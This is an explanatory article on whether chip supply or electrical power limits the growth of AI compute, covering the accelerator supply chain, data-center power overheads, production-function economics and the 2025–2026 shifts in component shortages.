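# Chips or Electricity: Which Limits the Growth of AI Compute?

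## What are AI chips made of, and how much power do they draw?

AI compute is the capacity to do the calculations needed to train and run AI systems. Almost all of it comes from AI accelerators, which are processors built for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Companies install hundreds of thousands of them in data centers, which supply the electricity and remove the heat. Adding compute therefore requires both new accelerators and the power to run them, and people in the industry disagree about which is scarcer.

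A watt is a rate of energy use, one joule per second, and a watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. The average American household uses about 29,000 watt-hours a day, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). Spread over 24 hours, that is a steady 1.2 kilowatts (thousand watts). Seattle uses around 9 million megawatt-hours a year, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's computing and power use. Dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of about one gigawatt (billion watts) for the whole city. Engineers size power plants, cables and data centers in watts because the equipment has to carry the highest load of the year, even if that load is rare.

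### From wafer to rack

An accelerator starts as a wafer, a twelve-inch silicon disc on which a factory prints circuits layer by layer. The finest layers require an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The companies whose names appear on the chips mostly rely on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to manufacture them. Nvidia and AMD design their processors and buy the wafers from TSMC. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data, Google sets the overall architecture of its TPU, while Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Amazon has its own accelerator, Trainium, and Huawei and Cambricon make rival chips in China.

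TSMC holds about 90% of the world's capacity for logic wafers at 5 nanometers and below, according to the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip component data. The "nanometer" figures are names for generations of production process. In 2026, leading-edge logic, the processor silicon made with the newest processes, comes mainly from TSMC's 3-nanometer family, N3. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which made up most of its AI chip sales from mid-2025, still use the 5-nanometer family.

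The wafer is then tested and cut into dies, the rectangles of silicon that do the arithmetic. One wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies, and a Blackwell GPU contains two. The dies stall if data arrive too slowly, so high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips, sits right beside them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. The amount per accelerator has grown quickly. Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in late 2022, has 80 gigabytes, while Nvidia lists 20.7 terabytes for a rack of 72 of its newer Rubin GPUs, or about 288 gigabytes each.

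Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory on one base. Virtually all high-end accelerators use TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Packaging can't begin until the memory is available, and a failure can ruin both the logic die and the memory. Epoch AI assumes that a typical accelerator enters packaging about eight weeks before it ships, and that its logic wafer was finished about two weeks before that. A shortage of wafers, memory or packaging is enough on its own to limit the number of finished accelerators.

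Nvidia or assemblers such as Dell and Supermicro put the finished accelerators into servers with ordinary processors and networking parts, and the servers go into racks. Blackwell GPUs usually come in the GB200 NVL72, a rack a little over two meters tall that holds 72 of them. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, compared with the 10 or so that a rack commonly draws in a data center without AI work. Air cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips. The coolant passes the heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers release it outside the building.

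Not every data center can support such racks. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) reports that Meta tore down a data center partway through construction because the old design supplied too little power for its floor space. It also reports that most existing designs were not ready for the GB200. Total data-center capacity in megawatts can therefore include capacity that these racks cannot use.

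### From power plant to rack

A data center gets electricity from the public grid, from on-site generation (power plants on its own side of the utility meter), or from both. The plan for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was to start on its own gas turbines and connect to the grid as it expanded.

Large sites sit near high-voltage transmission lines, which Ontiveros and colleagues put at 138, 230 or 345 kilovolts. Keeping the voltage high until the electricity is close to the machines reduces the power lost as heat in the wires. Power is voltage times current, so a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. The loss is I²R, where I is the current and R is the wire's resistance. In their example, a transformer lowers the voltage from 230 to 33 kilovolts and the current rises from about 350 to about 2,500 amps. At seven times the current, the same wire would lose roughly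 fifty times as much power.

But high voltage near people and buildings is dangerous, so the voltage comes down in stages:

1. At a substation on the site, large transformers lower it to between 11 and 33 kilovolts.
2. Switchgear, meaning cabinets of circuit breakers and meters, distributes the power around the campus.
3. Smaller transformers next to each data hall lower it again, to 415 volts in the United States.
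4. The current passes through an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries that can typically carry the load for five to ten minutes. If the grid fails, diesel generators start within about a minute.
5. Distribution units feed the racks, and power supplies and voltage regulators bring the electricity down to what a chip can use.

Vertiv, Schneider Electric and Eaton are among the main suppliers of this equipment. A rack can't use a power plant's spare gigawatt until every one of these links is in place, and Ostrovsky says the grid connection is the one that has delayed AI companies.

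### IT power and facility power

People quote a data center's size as either IT power or facility power, and confusing the two produces errors of 20% to 40%. IT power is the most that the computing equipment can draw, which covers the accelerators, the rest of the servers, and the switches and management computers around them. Facility power is the most that the whole site can draw, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

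Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Operators usually report it as a yearly average, but the peak matters more for sizing a grid connection, since cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-center database therefore uses a "peak PUE". Unless there is better evidence about a site, it assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers (the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. Google's average PUE across its data centers in 2025 was lower, at 1.09.

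About 40% of the power a facility draws reaches the accelerators, as Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems. A server draws 1.53 times the power of its GPUs, all IT equipment together draws 1.14 times the power of the servers, and the facility draws 1.4 times the IT power. Multiplying these ratios gives 2.44, so each watt of GPU power requires 2.44 watts at the site's connection. In a facility that draws 1,000 megawatts, around 410 go to GPUs, 217 to the other parts of the servers, 88 to the remaining IT equipment and 286 to cooling, lighting and losses.

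Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, gives a higher share, 50% to 60% for hyperscale data centers. Using Google's 1.09 instead of 1.4 in the same calculation raises the GPU share from 41% to 53%, which is within Ritchie's range. Most of the disagreement may come from which companies' data centers are considered and whether the share is of peak power or of energy used over a year.

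### How many accelerators one gigawatt can run

These overheads can be used to estimate how many GPUs a gigawatt can power. Ontiveros and colleagues put a GB200 rack at up to 130 kilowatts, or 1.81 kilowatts for each of its 72 GPUs, including each GPU's share of the server. Other IT equipment raises this by a factor of 1.14, to 2.06 kilowatts of IT power per GPU. Cooling and losses raise it by a further factor of 1.4, to 2.88 kilowatts of facility power. One gigawatt (a million kilowatts) of facility power can therefore run about 347,000 GPUs, in some 4,800 racks. A gigawatt of IT power could run about 486,000 GPUs.

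Published power figures for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, disagree. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports an increase in the GPU's power rating from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. With the GB200's overheads, the total would be 5.6 kilowatts per GPU, though a newer system may well have different overheads. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* fits 1,152 GPUs into 5 megawatts, or 4.3 kilowatts each. Nvidia describes a 100-megawatt "AI factory" with 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a configuration it labels MaxLPS, or 2.5 kilowatts each.

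| Accelerator | Power per chip, all in | Chips per gigawatt | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.7 kW | 575,000 | Cluster of 20,840 chips at 25.9 MW of IT power (Ontiveros and colleagues), peak PUE of 1.4 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 2.9 kW | 347,000 | 130 kW rack, overheads from Epoch AI |
| Rubin | 5.6 kW | 178,000 | Reported rating (Tom's Hardware), GB200 overheads |
| Rubin | 4.3 kW | 230,000 | Product specification (Supermicro) |
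| Rubin | 2.5 kW | 400,000 | 100 MW configuration (Nvidia) |

Nvidia's number is hard to reconcile with the reported rating, because it would leave only 0.2 kilowatts per GPU for processors, memory, networking and cooling combined. Either the GPUs in that configuration run well below their rated maximum, or the 100 megawatts cover less than the whole facility. For a site at full load, about 200,000 Rubin GPUs per gigawatt seems a safer estimate. All these calculations use the maximum draw.

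The number of chips that a gigawatt can power has fallen by more than half since the H100, but a gigawatt of Rubin chips does far more computing than a gigawatt of H100s because each chip does so much more. The number of chips is therefore a poor measure of either power or computing over time. Gigawatts are better for comparing chips with electricity, provided one specifies which kind of gigawatt.

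### The scale at the end of 2025 and in 2026

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts of facility power. For comparison, peak demand is about 31 gigawatts in New York State and 19 in the Netherlands. Epoch took the number of each type of chip sold by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, multiplied it by the chip's rated power, and multiplied again by 2.5 to account for everything else in the data center. It extrapolated part of the data for the last quarter of 2025.

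The 30 gigawatts is the power that all the chips counted would draw if they ran flat out at once, including some that had not yet been plugged in. People often cite it as the capacity of the world's AI data centers, but it is based on a count of chips, not a survey of data centers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that delivered chips can take time to install and bring online. In a separate estimate for the end of 2025, Epoch AI put total sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power) and the amount in operation at about 16 million. The gap comes from an assumption that every chip takes one quarter of a year to go from sale to operation, so it is not evidence of a power shortage.

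A second approach is to estimate power from the buildings. Epoch AI finds large AI sites in satellite images and permits, and where it lacks better information, it estimates their power from the cooling equipment. At one Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what the permit stated. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's database held 99 sites, with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power. The largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, at 1,246 megawatts of IT power. Weeks earlier, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had listed the same site at 946 megawatts, behind Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle. Figures for individual sites should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

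The 99 sites hold only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimated in early November that its database covered 45% of AI compute in operation, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Scaling up the 20.4 gigawatts gives a world total of about 45 gigawatts, with a range of 26 to 68. This estimate is rough because the coverage figure refers to compute, and the older sites missing from the database probably use more power for the same computing. Average draw is also lower than capacity, typically 60% to 80% of it.

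Measuring both chips and buildings in gigawatts lets us compare a year's growth in each. According to Ostrovsky, the power needs of data centers roughly double every year. If chip sales kept that pace, chips sold in 2025 account for about 15 of the 30 gigawatts. Running a year's new chips takes newly energized capacity, meaning data centers that are built, connected to a power source and able to run. Latitude Media reported that Amazon's cloud division added 3.8 gigawatts of data-center capacity in twelve months and Microsoft added 2 gigawatts. These were the two largest additions that year, though the totals include ordinary cloud computing. If a year's chips need more gigawatts than builders and utilities energize, some accelerators stay in storage, and if they need fewer, some powered data-center space goes unused.

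## What does it mean for one input to be the limit?

The simplest model of AI compute treats chips and power as strict complements, which means that they work only in a fixed ratio and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. Counting both in gigawatts of facility power makes that ratio one to one:

compute = min(chips, power)

The amount of AI compute that can run, measured by its power draw, is min(chips, power), the smaller of the two quantities. "Chips" is the power that all available accelerators would draw once installed, and "power" is energized capacity. Economists call this a Leontief production function.

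Suppose companies have enough chips to use 10 gigawatts but power connections for only 8. They can run 8 gigawatts of compute, and the remaining chips, almost 700,000 GB200 GPUs, sit in storage. Power is the binding constraint and chips are slack, because another gigawatt of power would put half of the stored chips to work and raise compute to 9 gigawatts, while another gigawatt of chips would go into storage and leave compute at 8.

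### Shadow prices

The shadow price of an input is the value of the extra output that one more unit would allow. In the example, a gigawatt of power has a shadow price of one gigawatt of compute, and a gigawatt of chips has a shadow price of zero. Suppose customers pay $12 billion a year to use a gigawatt of compute. A company with chips in storage would gain that $12 billion, minus electricity and upkeep, from another gigawatt of power, because it has already paid for the chips.

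Chips still have value when their shadow price is zero. If chips for 5 gigawatts disappeared, compute would fall from 8 gigawatts to 5. The zero means only that adding chips, or removing the 2 gigawatts' worth in storage, would not change the amount of compute.

Under a rule called complementary slackness, the unused amount of each input multiplied by its shadow price equals zero. For chips that is 2 × 0, and for power it is 0 × 1. More of an input is therefore worth something only if none of it is left over.

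If power rises from 8 gigawatts to 11, the first two added gigawatts run the stored chips and bring compute to 10, but the third has no chips to run. Power now has 1 gigawatt of slack and a shadow price of zero, while the shadow price of chips has risen from zero to one. Multiplying the old shadow price of power by three and adding the result to the original 8 gigawatts would have overestimated compute at 11 gigawatts, because shadow prices hold only for changes too small to switch the limit. At the crossing point, with 10 gigawatts of each input, adding more of just one doesn't increase compute, but losing some of either reduces it.

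More than one input can limit a producer at once if it can vary what it makes. *Duality*, by Van Roy and Mason, gives the example of a factory that makes cars and trucks and has four kinds of capacity. The most profitable mix uses all the metal stamping and engine assembly capacity, but leaves about a tenth of the car assembly capacity and more than half of the truck assembly capacity idle. One percent more stamping capacity would add $681,000 of profit, over seven times the $92,000 from one percent more engine assembly capacity. AI companies also have some choice of mix, since they can buy chips that do more computing per watt or chips that cost less. Chips and power could therefore both have a positive shadow price, meaning that a little more of either would add profit.

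### Chips that wait and buildings that wait

The min formula describes a single moment, but companies order chips and power years ahead, and one often arrives before the other. Stored chips lose value as better ones come out. If chips for a gigawatt cost $30 billion and lose a quarter of that each year, storing them for six months costs $3.75 billion. Suppose the building and its power equipment cost $12 billion but last for decades, so leaving them empty costs $1 billion a year in interest and upkeep. Waiting six months for chips then costs $0.5 billion.

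With costs like these, a company that can't be sure of either delivery date should plan for the building to be ready a little early. Some empty powered space is therefore normal, even when power is harder to get than chips. Chips in storage are stronger evidence of a power shortage than empty space is of a chip shortage, because storing chips is more expensive than leaving space empty.

Companies that plan well will mostly get their chips and power at the same time, and both can then look scarce. Suppose a gigawatt of compute earns $12 billion a year, while the chips cost $7.5 billion a year at normal prices and the building and electricity cost $2 billion. The remaining $2.5 billion is the most that suppliers can add to their prices before the project stops being worthwhile. Chipmakers might get $2 billion of it and turbine makers and landowners the rest, with the larger share going to whichever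 side finds it harder to expand. Both shortages are real, because the next gigawatt needs both inputs and a fall in the price of either would lead companies to order more of both.

Reports of delays often mention several inputs at once. The Information reported a wait of three to four years for new gas turbines, rising turbine prices, and delays in connecting to the grid, installing water cooling and getting Nvidia's chips running. Such a list alone isn't enough to tell which input would raise compute if there were more of it.

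### Power in one place and chips in another

Adding up chips and power across the world can hide a local shortage. Suppose region A has chips for 6 gigawatts and power for 4, and region B has chips for 4 and power for 5. Each region is limited by the smaller of its two numbers, so together they can run 4 + 4 = 8 gigawatts of compute. The combined totals, 10 for chips and 9 for power, would suggest 9. Moving a gigawatt of chips from A to B would let the two regions run 9.

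Companies' ability to build elsewhere also limits how high the price of power can rise in one region. Suppose a gigawatt of power for a year costs $600 million in region B, and building there instead of in region A adds $300 million a year for longer cables, new staff and slower service to customers. Companies will then pay up to $900 million in A. If the price in A were $1.5 billion, companies would save $600 million a year on each new gigawatt by building in B, and they would keep doing so until the difference in power prices fell to $300 million.

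This can take years, because finished buildings can't move and leases are long. The cost of moving limits only the price difference between the regions. If B runs short too, the price can rise to $2 billion there and $2.3 billion in A. A high price in one region is therefore a local problem if power is cheap elsewhere and moving there costs little, while high prices everywhere suggest a general shortage.

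### When one input can partly replace the other

The min formula allows no substitution at all, which is too strict. Most chips can run below their rated power and lose proportionally less speed than they save in electricity, so 10 gigawatts of chips sharing 8 gigawatts of power can do more computing than 8 gigawatts of chips at full power. Economists often describe partial substitution with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. With equal weights on chips and power, it is

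compute = [½ chips^ρ + ½ power^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% rise in the price of power relative to chips leads buyers to use about 5% more chips for each unit of power. As the elasticity falls to zero, the CES function turns into the min formula.

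The table applies the function to a case with enough chips to use 10 gigawatts but only 8 gigawatts of power. It measures compute by the gigawatts that chips doing the same work would draw at full power.

| Elasticity | Compute | Gain from 1 GW more power | Gain from 1 GW more chips | Ceiling if power stays at 8 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (min formula) | 8.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 8.7 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 9.5 |
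| 0.5 | 8.9 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 16 |
| 1 | 8.9 | 0.54 | 0.44 | none |

At any elasticity of substitution above zero, more of either input increases compute, so the question becomes which one adds more rather than which one binds. If the elasticity is below one, fixing one input still caps compute. With power fixed at 8 gigawatts and an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited chips would raise compute only from 8.9 gigawatts to 16. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the same formula to research labor and computing power. It cautions that estimates of elasticity often come from data in which the ratio of inputs varied only about twofold, so ceilings far outside that range are guesses.

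A little substitution can matter a lot when an input is a small part of total cost. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, studied Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022. In their simplest model, 20% less gas cuts national output by 20% if the elasticity of substitution is zero, but by only 2.7% if it is 0.05. Germany used about 20% less gas between July 2022 and March 2023. Production of chemicals, glass and other energy-intensive goods fell by up to 20%, but total industrial production fell only slightly. Nobody knows how the economy would have done with the gas, and Moll and colleagues were judging a disputed forecast that some of them had published in March 2022, so they had an interest in the result. Still, the outcome was far milder than the fall in output of up to 12% that some other studies had predicted.

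German firms could switch fuels or import ammonia instead of making it from gas, but a GPU runs only on electricity. The elasticity depends on how narrowly one defines the input. It is low between chips and electricity, and higher between grid power and on-site generation, because a turbine can replace a grid connection. Flexible demand also helps. According to S&P Global, an Nvidia system cut power consumption by 25% during periods of grid stress without interrupting critical work.

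The elasticity also rises with time. *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2019) found that in annual American data, fossil energy and the combination of capital and labor behave almost as strict complements. But energy-saving technology, which had barely advanced for decades, improved quickly after the oil shocks of the 1970s, so substitution was much greater in the long run. Chips and power may follow the same pattern. The min formula would then be nearly accurate over a few months, but less accurate over the years it takes to design more efficient chips.

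### Cost shares, growth and demand

At the prices assumed earlier, chips make up $30 billion of the $42 billion that a gigawatt of compute costs to build, or 71%, but that doesn't make them the limit. In the first example, 2 gigawatts of chips are already in storage, so more chips would add nothing. An input can be expensive because it costs a lot to make, even if suppliers could deliver any quantity at that price. A whole project can also stop for lack of a cheap input, such as a transformer.

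A change in an input's cost share is more informative. If buyers can't easily use less of the input, its share rises when its price does. Hassler and colleagues found this for fossil energy, whose share of American output was around 3% in 1949 and jumped with the first oil shock. They treat how closely the share followed the price as evidence that substitution was difficult.

The limit can also move from one input to the other while both remain scarce. Suppose buyers want 30 gigawatts of compute throughout. Chips start at 10 gigawatts and grow 50% a year, and power starts at 12 and grows 25% a year:

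| | Chips | Power | Compute | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 12 | 10 | Chips |
| After one year | 15 | 15 | 15 | Both |
| After two years | 22.5 | 18.75 | 18.75 | Power |

Power became the limit even though there was more of it every year. After two years there were also still too few chips for the 30 gigawatts that buyers wanted, but power was scarcer. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, make the same point about education. They argue that a country's lack of skills holds back its growth only when skills are scarcer than the other things firms need.

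If buyers want less than the available chips and power can supply, neither is the limit. If they want only 7 gigawatts in the first example, 3 gigawatts of chips and 1 gigawatt of power stand idle, and both shadow prices are zero. In practice, rents would fall before machines went idle, because owners who have already paid for their chips will keep running them until rents no longer cover electricity and upkeep.

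### How to tell which input is the limit

Economists who study poor countries have a similar problem, because nearly everything there seems to be in short supply. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, identifies which shortage limits growth by looking at prices and quantities together. When investment is low, high interest rates probably mean that savings are short, while low rates probably mean that too few projects are worth funding. A remedy based on the wrong diagnosis does little good and sometimes does harm. For example, if power is the limit, subsidizing chips would mostly add chips that sit unused.

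Santos and Hani list four signs that an input binds: its shadow price is high, more of it leads to more investment, firms try to get around the shortage, and activities that need little of it do better than those that need a lot. For AI compute, these signs correspond to the following observations.

| Observation | Power is the limit | Chips are the limit | Demand is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
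| Idle stock | Chips in storage | Empty powered space | Both |
| Rent for running compute | High | High | Low |
| Resale price of uninstalled chips | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Rent for powered space | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Premiums for speed | For turbines and connections | For early chip deliveries | Few |
| Old, inefficient chips | Owners replace them early | Owners keep them running | Owners switch them off |

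**Idle stock** is the most direct evidence, but only if there is more of it than ordinary delays would produce. If every chip takes three months to install, a company that receives 8 gigawatts of chips a year will always have about 2 gigawatts that are not yet running. A growing backlog is therefore stronger evidence than a large but steady one.

Rental prices for GPUs show that running compute is scarce, but not whether chips or power are short, because a running GPU needs both. Identifying the shortage requires separate prices for uninstalled chips and for powered space. Electricity tariffs are a poor substitute. Santos and Hani warn that subsidized tariffs and power cuts can keep the price of electricity from reflecting its real scarcity. Where a regulator sets the tariff, a shortage can lengthen the wait for power while the price stays the same.

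**Premiums for speed** show how much companies will pay to get power sooner. Suppose a utility offers power at $60 per megawatt-hour in three years, and a company instead pays $100 for on-site generation that can start in one. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so the company pays about $350 million a year extra, and getting power sooner must be worth at least that much to it. But the company could still get power, and the premium is small beside the $12 billion that the compute could earn. The purchase therefore shows a shortage of grid connections, and would show a shortage of power only if turbines were also hard to get.

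An article from INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, reports that new data centers in many regions are waiting for power and grid approval, not hardware. Power is delaying those projects, but more of it would raise the world's total compute only if there are spare chips to put in them. Otherwise, their owners would have to outbid other buyers for chips that would have run anyway.

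How a company would spend an extra dollar shows which input limits it only if we account for what it already owns. At the prices above, a company starting from nothing would spend 71 cents of the dollar on chips because chips cost more. A company with chips in storage that would draw 2 gigawatts should spend the dollar on power.

An unexpected change in supply shows more clearly which input is the limit. If a factory delivers a gigawatt more of chips than anyone planned for, and compute rises by a gigawatt within a few months, chips were the limit. If the chips go into storage instead, power was the limit. Such surprises are rare, because suppliers usually announce new capacity well in advance and buyers plan around it.

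## How do wafers, memory and packaging limit chip output?

The min formula also applies within the chip industry, where the three inputs are logic wafers, memory and packaging. Packaging was the scarcest at the start of 2025, and memory was the scarcest at the end of that year. In 2026, leading-edge logic also became scarce.

### 2025: from packaging to memory

Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four largest accelerator designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its logic wafers from 3- to 5-nanometer processes.

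To estimate the supply of logic wafers, Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, then scaled the result up to include other manufacturers, which gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI interpolated linearly between analysts' year-end figures, which rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. For HBM, it used Micron's estimates of the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. To estimate how much of this supply AI chips used, it multiplied the number of each chip that designers had sold or held in stock by the silicon, memory and packaging needed per chip, including production losses.

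To allow for production time, Epoch AI compared sales with logic supply from about 16 weeks earlier and memory and packaging supply from about 8 weeks earlier. Many inputs are uncertain, so it gave each wafer price, delay and failure rate a lowest, most likely and highest value. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly drew a random value for every input and calculated the shares. The published shares are the medians of the results.

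Doubling the four designers' output at once would have required new packaging lines and new memory capacity, because they already had over 90% of the HBM and packaging. They would also have needed 24% of the logic wafers instead of 12%, but they could have outbid makers of phones and PCs for the difference.

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, repeatedly said CoWoS was sold out, and SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their HBM for the year. This is better evidence of a shortage than accelerators' high share of the supply. HBM and CoWoS exist mostly for accelerators, so accelerators would use most of the supply even in a glut.

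Epoch AI's more detailed data, which gives slightly lower shares for the whole year, shows the limit shifting from packaging to memory during 2025. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded quickly, and their share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year. Their share of HBM rose from 64–68% during 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025, mainly because Blackwell GPUs carry much more of it. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled in a year when the market doubled.

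Epoch AI can't observe what happened to the 14% to 17% of CoWoS capacity that the four designers didn't use in late 2025. It may have gone to other companies or stood idle, or it may be an error in the estimate. Epoch AI also infers the number of chips from revenue, and it has no figures for the parts that Google's and Amazon's suppliers hold in stock. The main limitation is that the data show what designers used, not what they would have bought if more had been available. The data can therefore suggest which component was short, but not how many more accelerators a larger supply would have allowed.

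HBM was also the most expensive component. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent $52.1 billion on chip components in 2025, of which $31.5 billion (60%) went to HBM, 16% to packaging and 13% to logic. As with chips and data centers, these shares are little help in identifying which input is the limit. The next shortage was in logic, which had the smallest share of the three.

### 2026: too few 3-nanometer wafers

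Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X all use TSMC's N3 process, and so do many of the ordinary processors and networking chips used alongside them. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimated in March that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. It concluded that a shortage of silicon, both logic and memory, had replaced packaging and data-center power as the main limit on AI compute.

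The rise from 12% to nearly 60% is partly due to different definitions. Epoch AI's 12% is accelerators' share of the 3- and 5-nanometer families together, while the 60% is a share of N3 alone and includes processors and networking chips. The shift was still large. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers than all four AI designers combined used for accelerators.

These figures come from models that one firm, SemiAnalysis, sells to the industry, and outsiders can't check most of the inputs. Epoch AI's estimates of N3 output in 2025 were 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's in each quarter, so the starting point seems about right, but there is no such check on the forecast for 2027.

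TSMC was slow to expand after the AI boom began in late 2022, and its capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. It is now short of cleanrooms, the nearly dust-free halls that house chipmaking machines, so it has nowhere to put more machines. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its N3 lines above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some production steps to other factories. They still expected it to fall short of demand for two years.

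TSMC has responded to the shortage more by turning down orders than by raising prices. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that when Google asked for more wafers, TSMC could offer perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026. He said Nvidia got most of the N3 supply because it had committed earlier, with orders that it couldn't cancel. Patel called the Google story his own narrative, pieced together from supply-chain data. If he is right, TSMC's wafers are like electricity sold at a regulated tariff, in that some buyers can't get all they want because the price doesn't rise enough to balance supply and demand.

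Phones are the next largest use of N3, with 437,000 wafers planned for 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculated what would happen if some of these went to accelerators instead:

| Share of phone wafers moved | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

The larger case gives 6.4 Rubin GPUs per wafer. At that rate, the smaller case gives 140,000 GPUs, or about 0.1 million. At 200,000 Rubin GPUs per gigawatt of facility power, the larger case's 0.7 million GPUs would draw 3.5 gigawatts. That is a useful amount compared with the roughly 15 gigawatts of AI chips sold in 2025, but it would require a quarter of the phone industry's best wafers.

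The extra 0.7 million GPUs, at 288 gigabytes each, would also need about 200 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), nearly 5% of the total demand that Chiam and colleagues' figures imply for 2026. Logic and memory supplies were close enough to balance that easing one shortage would soon have made the other the limit.

By October 2026, TSMC was expanding its N3 capacity. UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), a summary of its investor conference, lists three new N3 factories around the world and a further one in Tainan that should reach volume production in the first half of 2028. TSMC also plans to convert some of its 5-nanometer capacity to N3, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). It expects to more than double the capacity of its newer 2-nanometer family in 2027, which will help phone makers move off N3 and free capacity for AI companies.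 Even so, Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC kept its 2026 capital budget at $60 billion to $64 billion while raising its sales forecast.

### Why packaging eased

Packaging is simpler than making wafers, and TSMC expanded it faster. Epoch AI's sources put CoWoS capacity at 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, about 40% more than a year earlier. TSMC has also outsourced CoWoS work to ASE and Amkor, two packaging specialists, and Google and Amazon have begun to use EMIB, a rival method from Intel. In March Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as "tight but easing".

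TSMC may still have little packaging capacity to spare. It plans its packaging to match its N3 output, since a packaging line with no dies to package earns nothing. If N3 output suddenly jumped, packaging might well become the limit again. Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, said in October that demand for CoWoS was still strong and that TSMC would provide enough, according to Focus Taiwan. A year or two earlier, TSMC had been telling customers that CoWoS was sold out.

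### Why HBM takes so much silicon

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that HBM4, the generation Rubin uses, needs nearly four times as much.

HBM needs more area per bit than ordinary memory partly because of its wiring. An HBM stack has 8 or 12 layers of memory on top of a base die. Power and data pass between the layers through tiny vertical connections called through-silicon vias, which take up space that could otherwise hold memory. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, compared two SK Hynix products and found that ordinary DDR4 memory stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimeter, while HBM3 stores 0.16. HBM3 therefore needs 1.85 times the area for the same number of bits, even if every die works.

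Production losses add to this, because a single bad bond can ruin a whole stack. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, all the bonds succeed in 92% of stacks with 8 memory layers (0.99⁸) and 89% of stacks with 12 (0.99¹²). Dividing 1.85 by the 12-layer yield of 0.89 gives about 2.1 times the area. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from dies that fail before stacking, which Patel and colleagues consider the larger problem. It is also hard to deliver enough power through the vias to the upper layers. The base die also uses silicon without storing any data.

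Accelerators use HBM anyway because it is so fast. Each time a language model writes a token (a word or part of one), the GPU has to read the model's parameters and its record of the conversation from memory. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data lines that each carry about 10 gigabits a second, for a total of about 2.5 terabytes a second. Patel estimates that ordinary DDR5 memory in the same space along the chip's edge would deliver 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, or 20 to 40 times less, so the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data.

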